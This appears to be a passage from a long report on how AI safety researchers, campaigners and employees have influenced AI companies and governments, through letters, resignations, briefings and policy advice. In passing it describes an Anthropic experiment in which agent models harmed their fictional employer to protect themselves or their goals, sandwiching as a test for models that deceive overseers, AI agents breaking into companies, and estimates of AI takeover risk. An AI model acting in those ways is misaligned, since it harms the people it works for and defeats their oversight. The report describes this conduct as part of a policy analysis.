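Altman and Musk then chose a remedy that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had recommended. In an interview quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a few, and Altman said he expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence but that it would "just be open source". Bostrom had warned that competing developers would be tempted to neglect safety. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's launch was a disaster. In 2021 he wrote that it had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among researchers, and that nothing else Musk did could make up for the resulting damage to humanity's chances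 of survival.

So work done apart from products can change a very large decision, and here it may have hastened what Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared. But some of Yudkowsky's readers think DeepMind and OpenAI were the better outcome, because powerful AI would otherwise have come from finance or from companies with no interest in the risks. Either way, Yudkowsky and Bostrom could not steer the people they had alarmed, whereas someone on OpenAI's founding team might at least have argued for a different plan.

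### MIRI's objections to Cotra's proposal

MIRI's researchers also commented on the 2021 proposal in which Ajeya Cotra set out the influence argument. Her draft said that most people at MIRI would probably find work on large models unpromising or harmful, which Yudkowsky thought was unfair. He said MIRI might fund a project as good as OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries if someone proposed one and Open Philanthropy did not fund it. Cotra changed her description of his view to "cautious relative optimism".

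In comments that MIRI (2021) publicised that April, Yudkowsky objected mainly to the method in Cotra's draft, which suggested training GPT-3 on human feedback until its medical advice improved. The model evidently contained a great deal of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to find that knowledge inside the model instead. Training on feedback treats the model as a black box, and he thought everyone would die if people still understood AI so poorly when it became superhuman.

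He was more interested in sandwiching, Cotra's plan to train a model with help from less expert people and check it against experts. It could test whether a method stops a model from deceiving people who are easily fooled, while others can still catch the deception. But he warned that a method that passed might not keep working. Its success might depend on the model being too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or on the model facing the same kinds of problem in testing as in training. A much more capable system would not meet these conditions, so he wanted researchers to list them whenever they reported a success.

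Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that a team trying to make GPT-3 give good medical advice would spend most of its time on engineering specific to medicine. He thought the team would learn more about alignment by trying to make the model answer questions honestly, since it could try many methods quickly without having to satisfy people who wanted medical help. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a test of whether researchers had chosen a hard enough problem. She feared that asking for honesty would produce dull work on mistakes people could already spot. Hubinger found this persuasive but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

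Hubinger had noticed that the work that earns a safety researcher an engineering manager's respect often teaches the least about safety. A researcher building a reputation may therefore spend years on the wrong problems, a drawback that the influence argument tends to leave out. Hubinger joined Anthropic in 2023 and came to lead a team that tests its alignment methods. Like Carlsmith and Karnofsky, he got a post at a developer without first working to improve a chatbot.

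### The extinction statement, a bestseller and ControlAI's briefings

Until 2023, most politicians had never had to take a position on whether AI might kill everyone. That March, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky that called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. People laughed when a reporter asked about it at a White House briefing.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 AI professors. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which made it hard to dismiss the idea as a fantasy of people who didn't understand the technology.

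Political leaders responded quickly. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and in June he announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley warned of "catastrophic" harm, though it did not mention extinction.

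The statement probably made the subject respectable, but it is unlikely to have caused the summit. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement was published, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. ChatGPT's success and Hinton's departure from Google that month had also alarmed people. The statement asked for no particular action, so the executives gave up nothing by signing, and some newspapers suspected them of seeking publicity or favourable regulation. That March, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no frontier developer agreed.

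Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, asked for far more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers do not design an AI's goals. Training adjusts an enormous number of parameters until the model performs well, and nobody can read from the parameters what the model will pursue once it is more capable than its makers. They think almost any such goal would conflict with keeping people alive, so they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The book made the New York Times bestseller list on 5 October.

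Thirteen days after the book came out, the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit frontier models for government testing before release, including tests for scheming and loss of control. The book is unlikely to have prompted the bill, because the senators had already proposed licensing powerful AI models in 2023, after hearing evidence from Bengio and Amodei. Congress has not passed the bill, and no government has proposed the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

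ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, asks legislators for meetings, explains the risk of extinction and invites them to support a public statement. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, says she had met more than 70 British lawmakers by May 2025 and more than 140 later. They included members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that few had heard the case before. By December 2025, over 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

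That is a lot for such a small operation to achieve, and it suggests that legislators will listen to people without technical achievements. But the campaign was asking ministers to keep a promise Labour had already made in its 2024 manifesto, to introduce binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and Britain still had no such law in autumn 2026. In Canada, where Samuel Buteau worked alone for ControlAI, a cross-party group of MPs signed a similar statement. Parliament also held a series of hearings on superintelligence, which gave campaigners access but didn't oblige the government to do anything.

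### Hinton, Bengio and technical prestige

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had more standing than either Yudkowsky or ControlAI. They did much of the research that made modern neural networks possible, and they are the two most cited computer scientists. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Most of this recognition was for making AI more capable. Neither had worked on RLHF or was famous for safety research when he began warning about extinction in 2023.

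Hinton has used his fame mainly to warn the public. Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that on the day of his Nobel Prize Hinton said he was proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman. He meant Ilya Sutskever, and Altman returned to his job five days after the firing. Governments have asked for Hinton's advice but have not taken it. In 2024 he told the BBC that he had recommended a universal basic income to officials in Downing Street, but Britain did not introduce one. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio had publicly supported.

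Hinton came closest to a policy result over OpenAI's structure. In April 2025 he joined former OpenAI employees and others in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from ending its nonprofit's control. Less than two weeks later OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge, and attributed the change to discussions with the attorneys general and hearing from civic leaders. Hinton's name drew attention to the letter, but only the attorneys general could have blocked the plan, and Musk was also suing over it.

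Bengio has a stronger claim. The European Commission made him one of the chairs who drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025. His group dealt with technical measures to reduce the gravest risks. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and most of the large American developers signed at least its safety chapter. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026. The EU had already passed the law, so Bengio influenced what companies would have to do to comply rather than whether the EU regulated these models, much as Irving did on a smaller scale with the wording of the Seoul commitments.

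Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and this official role may have limited what he could say, because the report has to be acceptable to the many governments that support it. When he announced an update in October 2025, the ControlAI adviser Connor Leahy praised the effort but complained that it left out superintelligence, extinction and loss of control.

Judging by these two careers, a reputation for capabilities research gives a researcher more access to government than a reputation for safety. This weakens the influence argument, since an ambitious young researcher who wanted influence above all might do better to make models more powerful. Famous scientists disagree about the risks, though, so a government can choose one who shares its view. LeCun, who is as eminent as Bengio, dismisses the risk of extinction, and France appointed him to its AI committee in 2023.

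### Political will or better research?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued in 2026 that the main obstacle to reducing AI risk was a lack of political will. Companies already knew of many useful precautions they had not taken. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59%. Segerie also quoted Buck Shlegeris, who now thought about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger of misaligned AI. But Shlegeris had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies would adopt.

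Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate the effect of greater political effort on the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% in roughly today's conditions, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. With a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown, he first put it at 7% and later at 19%. These are one forecaster's guesses, but even by his later estimate, a lack of political effort still accounts for about 58% of the risk, down from about 84%.

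Segerie thinks his colleagues do too much research and too little advocacy. By one count, American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would prefer equal numbers or even a majority of advocates. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had never had a proper conversation about the risk. In Congress, 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He said the number was doubling every five and a half months, but this can't be true of the whole period. If the handful was five, reaching 40 took three doublings in more than three years, or one about every 13 months.

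Segerie acknowledged that he runs an organisation that does the work he wants funders to support. His own evidence also suggests that persuasion is slow. In a well-known experiment by the political scientists Broockman and Kalla, a ten-minute conversation with a doorstep campaigner shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concluded that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere.

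Another argument from 2026, more critical of technical research, is that safety research without regulation can put a more reckless company in the lead than if nobody had done the research. Suppose researchers invent a safeguard that adds two months to a six-month development cycle. If nobody enforces its use, a cautious company adopts it and produces three models in two years, while a reckless rival produces four. The rival attracts more investment and has better AI to help with its research, so the gap grows.

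The argument's proponent thought its weakest premise was that careful companies develop AI more slowly. That premise fails for RLHF and Constitutional AI, which companies had commercial reasons to adopt. The argument does apply to safeguards with a substantial alignment tax, such as protection against theft by states. Anthropic's decision to stop promising that it would take the costliest measures alone is consistent with the argument in those cases.

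The best reply to both arguments is that a government can't require a safeguard that doesn't exist. California could write SB 53 quickly because companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years. A minister convinced of the danger will ask what to do, and a regulator can't enforce "make it safe". Richard Ngo has warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can lead to racing and new companies, and gave OpenAI as an example.

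Segerie accepts much of this. He wants research that turns political will into specific requirements, and he regrets that nobody has packaged defences like Anthropic's classifiers for smaller companies to install. All his presentations to policymakers now include an Anthropic experiment in which AI models, acting as agents in a fictional company, harmed their employer to protect themselves or their goals. So an advocate with no link to Anthropic relies on applied research that only became possible with capable models.

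A tested measure is not enough either. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. The American government's AI Action Plan endorsed this screening, but Segerie pointed out that it was still not mandatory. If officials do not require a relatively cheap precaution that experts have recommended for years, another research paper is unlikely to persuade them.

### Working inside institutions or campaigning outside them

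Segerie used to deliver a prepared message in meetings regardless of what the official wanted to talk about. This approach, which he calls the bazooka, can work with a parliament, which has hundreds of members to try, but in a government only three or four people may matter for AI policy, and they know one another. He now prefers to find out what an official is working on and help with that, for example by sending a short note or an introduction. Weeks or months later, when there is some trust between them, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's real concern.

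The public never sees about 70% of CeSIA's work, such as memos for a single policymaker. Segerie thinks this approach suits France, where the president and a few advisers have more control over AI policy than parliament does. He would run a campaign like ControlAI's there if he had three times the staff, but not as his main strategy.

This resembles the influence argument, with a well-timed memo in place of a technique, and it has similar drawbacks. Segerie admits that an adviser who never raises the real danger becomes a sycophant. He described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The text named no specific risk, to avoid putting officials off. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent its own submission. Yet CeSIA had once removed the page about risks from its website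 to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

This kind of access can also disappear after an election, as the American testers found when Trump replaced Biden. Campaigners who have convinced much of the public or a legislature don't have to start again with each new minister.

People disagree about how much insiders' private work has achieved. Segerie listed several developments in AI governance and credited insiders with many of them, but said that CeSIA had taken part in only some. A colleague suggested that public pressure had made officials willing to listen. Segerie partly agreed, but said that somebody still had to take the opportunity. A critic who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the outcomes it seemed to claim. He also thought that secrecy protects bad work. People criticise a public campaign when it makes a mistake, he said,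 but an adviser who gives a minister poor advice in private may damage everyone's access without anyone finding out. Segerie then edited his account to say that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the relevant meetings.

Some of CeSIA's claims are easier to check. The G7's Hiroshima process asks AI companies to answer a public questionnaire about their safety practices, and Segerie says CeSIA made sure it covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Drafts and correspondence could confirm this. He measures his success largely by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations.

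Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to that measure, arguing that officials adopt wording they already find acceptable, so a high count may show only that the adviser has learned what they like to hear. The Hiroshima questions are a fair test of his objection. A company can answer a question about its risk thresholds without changing them, so CeSIA's additions will have influenced developers only if some company adopts a stricter threshold because it must answer publicly.

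## Employee letters, refusals and resignations

Employees have a power that advisers and campaigners lack, because a company can't build its products without them. OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023, when hundreds of them got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Very few of them worked on safety.

If the influence argument is right, a safety researcher who has made something the company needs should also be hard to ignore when she objects. Since 2024, employees of frontier developers, only some of whom had done applied safety work, have objected several times by refusing to sign an agreement, writing joint letters and resigning in public.

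### Kokotajlo's refusal and the letter of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

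The news site Vox published the terms in May, the same week Leike and Sutskever resigned. Altman wrote on 18 May that the threat to employees' equity had left him "embarrassed", and said the agreement would change, TechRepublic reported. Soon afterwards OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their equity, as Kokotajlo did, and released most of them from the promise.

This counts as a changed decision because OpenAI gave up legal power over its critics. Leaked documents and the timing probably mattered as much as Kokotajlo's sacrifice. The clause was very hard to defend in public whoever complained about it, so it did not matter that his work had not improved OpenAI's products. When Habryka exposed similar agreements at Anthropic that summer, Anthropic backed down as well.

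On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had little duty to tell anyone. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

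1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away a critic's equity
2. to provide an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
3. to let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

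Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer still working at an AI company who gave his name. Three of the seven named signers had helped to develop RLHF. Daniel Ziegler was the first author of the 2019 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-2, and Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright had co-written the InstructGPT paper. In Hollander's terms, these three should have had plenty of credit at OpenAI, but they had left by the time they dissented openly.

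The letter had little visible effect on the companies. Two weeks before it, OpenAI had already promised to change its exit agreement. OpenAI had also set up a new Safety and Security Committee the week before the letter, according to VentureBeat. No frontier developer is known to have accepted all four commitments. California's SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and banned retaliation. Its protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an engineer who trains models and is frightened by the results has less protection.

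Signing an employee letter helped some people reach legislators. William Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, testified to the Senate in September 2024. Saunders (2024) said he had resigned because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence by themselves. He supported a proposal by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley for an independent oversight body, which Congress has not created.

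Former employees had a better chance of success when they wrote to someone with the power to act. Nine of them joined Hinton and others in asking two attorneys general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman, 2025), shortly before the company changed its plan.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, two years after the Right to Warn letter, was much milder and had many more signatories. In it, employees of frontier developers warned that their companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down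 yet.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers on the first day. The total had reached 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who also relays a count by Andrew Trask of signers as a share of each company's staff:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
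|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

LinkedIn figures are rough and include people in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Nobody has published the share of signers who work on safety. Of the 20 signers listed first, only two, Anca Dragan at Google and Summer Yue at Meta, have "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles, though several others, including Jan Leike, do safety work. But these 20 are mostly famous or senior people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so their jobs don't show what the other signers do.

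Dario Amodei signed too, so it is hard to see the letter as staff putting pressure on their employer. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. In 2024 employees had asked their companies to accept limits, and those still at OpenAI had signed anonymously. The 2026 letter instead asked the government to make preparations, and the employees' bosses supported it. The companies had almost nothing to lose by agreeing, since a slowdown that bound every competitor would not put any of them behind.

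The mild wording also attracted people with different views on a slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether one would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and said the world had to coordinate to slow it down. Before the letter, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees across the industry publicly asked for all developers, including their own, to be shut down. He could still be right, because the letter's more than one thousand signers asked for better tools rather than a shutdown.

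Gold (2026) pointed out in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. The break-in could explain his remark, many of the signatures and the training pause OpenAI announced in August, so it is hard to attribute anything at OpenAI to the letter alone.

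The US government could already restrict access to a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. But neither these controls on individual companies' models nor the White House Accord provided the international tools that the signers requested.

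John Schulman, who had led the team that built ChatGPT, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That may be its main achievement, because an executive who proposes a joint slowdown now knows that many people at rival companies would welcome one. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves without waiting for the government, which they could already have done without the letter.

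### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had never done safety research professionally. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role. He decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

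In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He therefore had no wrongdoing to reveal and rejected the label "whistleblower", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He thought he was only saying in public what researchers already said to one another.

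His post had more than 115 million views when Axios published the interview and 169 million by 13 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compared this with about 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI and 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. A view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen. Still, a man few people had heard of got about 28 times as many views as Leike, who had helped to invent RLHF and had run two safety teams.

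paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also said that it could happen in the next few years. Reporters could check Coxon's claim about what insiders believe by asking insiders, and found safety researchers who agreed with him and still had their jobs. So applied safety work did contribute to the effect of his resignation, although the work was other people's.

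The attention had other causes too. AI agents had been breaking into companies all summer. Researchers at nonprofits quickly passed Coxon's message on, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. His critics saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he had made the decision alone and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. Kokotajlo, whom he met before leaving, told him it was the right decision.

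Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes their proposals, which ranged from a select committee on AI to a ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing. But the Republican leaders of both chambers showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility with him.

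The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further and credited Coxon with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators block dangerous models. Neither Solender, writing the day before, nor paddo, writing the day after, mentions such a bill. paddo says only that Cruz called the posts "scary as hell". Without better evidence, the bill should not count as a result of the resignation.

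Within days of Coxon's post, the heads of rival companies started to talk about slowing down. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier four days after the post, and then said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Amodei had signed a letter on the same subject in July, so Coxon may have affected the essay's timing more than its content. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI, whereas Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. This is a little unfair, given Coxon's suggestion of a ban, though he offered no plan for getting one.

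Coxon's clearest gain was access to policymakers. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted new rules for AI companies. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. Menin already had her bills when he testified. One proposal would give whistleblowers a share of any fines AI companies paid because of their reports. Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" for AI systems, a popular idea, would not be enough without a slowdown.

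### Ten people on the inside

People who resign can no longer change their company from within, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks a few of them could do a lot by staying. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined a careless company in a hurry, where ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own models might turn against it. Its leaders do not, though they sometimes talk about the dangers of AI.

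These ten have a small budget and little goodwill. Shlegeris thought they could keep their jobs if dismissing them was more trouble than keeping them. Their safety measures would have to be cheap and unobtrusive, because managers would cancel anything that slowed the product teams. Within those limits, many technology companies let employees work on whatever they think is worthwhile. He concluded that ten such people were much better than none, since they could introduce some precautions, collect evidence that might persuade their colleagues, and use research by the much larger number of worried people outside the company.

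Shlegeris makes a smaller claim than the influence argument. His ten employees never change what the company builds or its release dates. They reduce the danger by doing work that nobody bothers to stop. This doesn't require executives to listen, but it is useful only if precautions that take little effort remove a good part of the risk.

Several readers thought he was too optimistic even so. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that almost anything useful disturbs someone else's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means bothering that team. He also doubted that the ten would get the 3% of the company's computing power that Shlegeris sometimes imagined. Ten people would be 1% of the staff in a company of 1,000 researchers, and Shah expected managers to give them less than that share, perhaps 0.3%, because their work would be less useful to the company.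 He thought they could still do some good with that.

A second group of objections concerned what a company might do about such people. It could separate its teams so that safety staff never learn about the riskiest work. It could stop hiring people who worry about catastrophe because it sees them as troublemakers. If AI systems take over most of the research, a handful of trusted people could run the most important project in secret. Shah replied that teams in a large company lose track of one another without anyone planning it, which makes the separation of safety staff more likely and harder to blame on anyone.

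Readers also asked Shlegeris whether his argument meant fewer people should resign. He said most of the people he knew who had resigned did so because they found the company unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advised people to stay if their company had very few safety staff, but thought this mattered less at Anthropic, where many others would do the work. One reader answered that people who leave have seen the company from inside, so their departure suggests that staying would have achieved little. That is reasonable, but someone who is worn out may be a poor judge of what a more patient colleague could do.

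OpenAI's Superalignment team had a public promise of computing power and far more prestige than the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario would have, but leaders still refused its requests. The team needed large amounts of a scarce resource, which Shlegeris advises the ten to avoid asking for. Its failure supports that advice, but also shows how little the advice leaves safety staff to ask for.

### How employment changes what researchers do and say

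A company rarely needs to order safety researchers to work on products, because it can fund the safety work that also improves its next model and underfund the rest. Some critics therefore advise engineers never to join a frontier developer. One of them argues that most safety work there enables or excuses building more powerful models without solving the hard problems, and cites RLHF as alignment research that made chatbots marketable. On this view, an employee who wants to steer the company has to gain influence, avoid being co-opted while rising, push against the company's financial interests and withstand the reaction. The critic thinks that safety-minded people at OpenAI already tried this and lost.

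Another critic is more concerned that companies can use a visible safety team to attract idealistic engineers, who then work on something else, and to argue against stricter laws. He complained to the career advice charity 80,000 Hours that it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including one in IT support, as ways to help with AI safety. The charity removed one of the listings he questioned and kept most of them.

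His opponents thought even a largely ceremonial safety job could be worth having. Engineers who build models may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about it. An employee can also leave a written record of objections, and will be there if the company's politics change. He asked when such employees would resist if they were not doing so already. Outsiders cannot answer that, because a patient employee and a captured one look the same until the company makes a decision that should provoke an objection.

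Some employees say they are waiting to sound the alarm at the decisive moment. The first critic doubted this plan too, arguing that companies will show their most alarming results only to senior people, that a whistleblower gets one chance, and that there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Coxon's resignation fits the last point but weakens the first, because he drew more attention than anyone before him without being senior or having a secret to tell.

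Employment also affects what researchers say in public. The Google DeepMind researcher who doubted that 50 employees would call for a shutdown said that staff at large companies need the communications department's trust to speak to journalists, and that some companies insist on checking podcasts before they appear. He thought someone who kept calling the race to build superintelligence insane would probably lose permission to give interviews. He was more worried that executives would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them in private. He therefore avoided subjects on which he could not say anything worthwhile, and accepted that listeners might draw some wrong conclusions about his views.

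His opponent in that discussion thought this was close to deception. Companies give alignment research as one of the main reasons they should be allowed to continue, so the public may take a cheerful alignment researcher as a sign that experts have things under control. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind said that while at OpenAI he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when he hardly cared about keeping his job. Looking back, he often couldn't identify anything specific he should have feared. But Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of human extinction under his own name and kept his job, so the pressure to stay quiet varies between companies, and perhaps with how many colleagues have already spoken.

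Studies of what companies publish give some evidence beyond personal accounts. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, by research approach. They found few or no papers on some approaches that companies have little incentive to pursue, such as preventing failures that arise when many AI systems interact. Strauss and colleagues compared safety papers published up to March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias.

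Both findings are consistent with capture, but they don't show that joining a company changes anyone's mind. Companies may hire people who already prefer the research that suits them, and may keep other work unpublished. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to follow researchers before and after they took a job, and compare them with people who turned down similar offers. Nobody seems to have done this. The Pacing the Frontier letter is the nearest thing to a survey, and it includes only people willing to sign.

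### Influence before accepting a job

Job candidates may have some leverage before any of these pressures begin. An anonymous employee of an AI company has argued that people with an offer are unusually well placed to ask for changes, since the company has just decided it wants them. They can say they would be more likely to accept if the alignment team had more staff or the company published a safety plan. If they turn the offer down, they can tell the recruiter why. Recruiters have to explain to their managers why they lost a candidate, and if enough candidates give the same reason, it may eventually reach someone who can act on it.

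The employee claimed to have seen candidates win concessions, but did not name a company or describe what had changed. The best-known comparison involves existing employees. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, around a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The victory did not last, because in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

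Joe Carlsmith got an agreement from Anthropic about publishing, but it protected his own independence and did not change the company's policies. A company-wide change is harder to get when the company can offer the job to someone else. Candidates who are hard to replace have the most leverage, and at a frontier developer those may well be people like Coxon, who know how to train a more powerful model.
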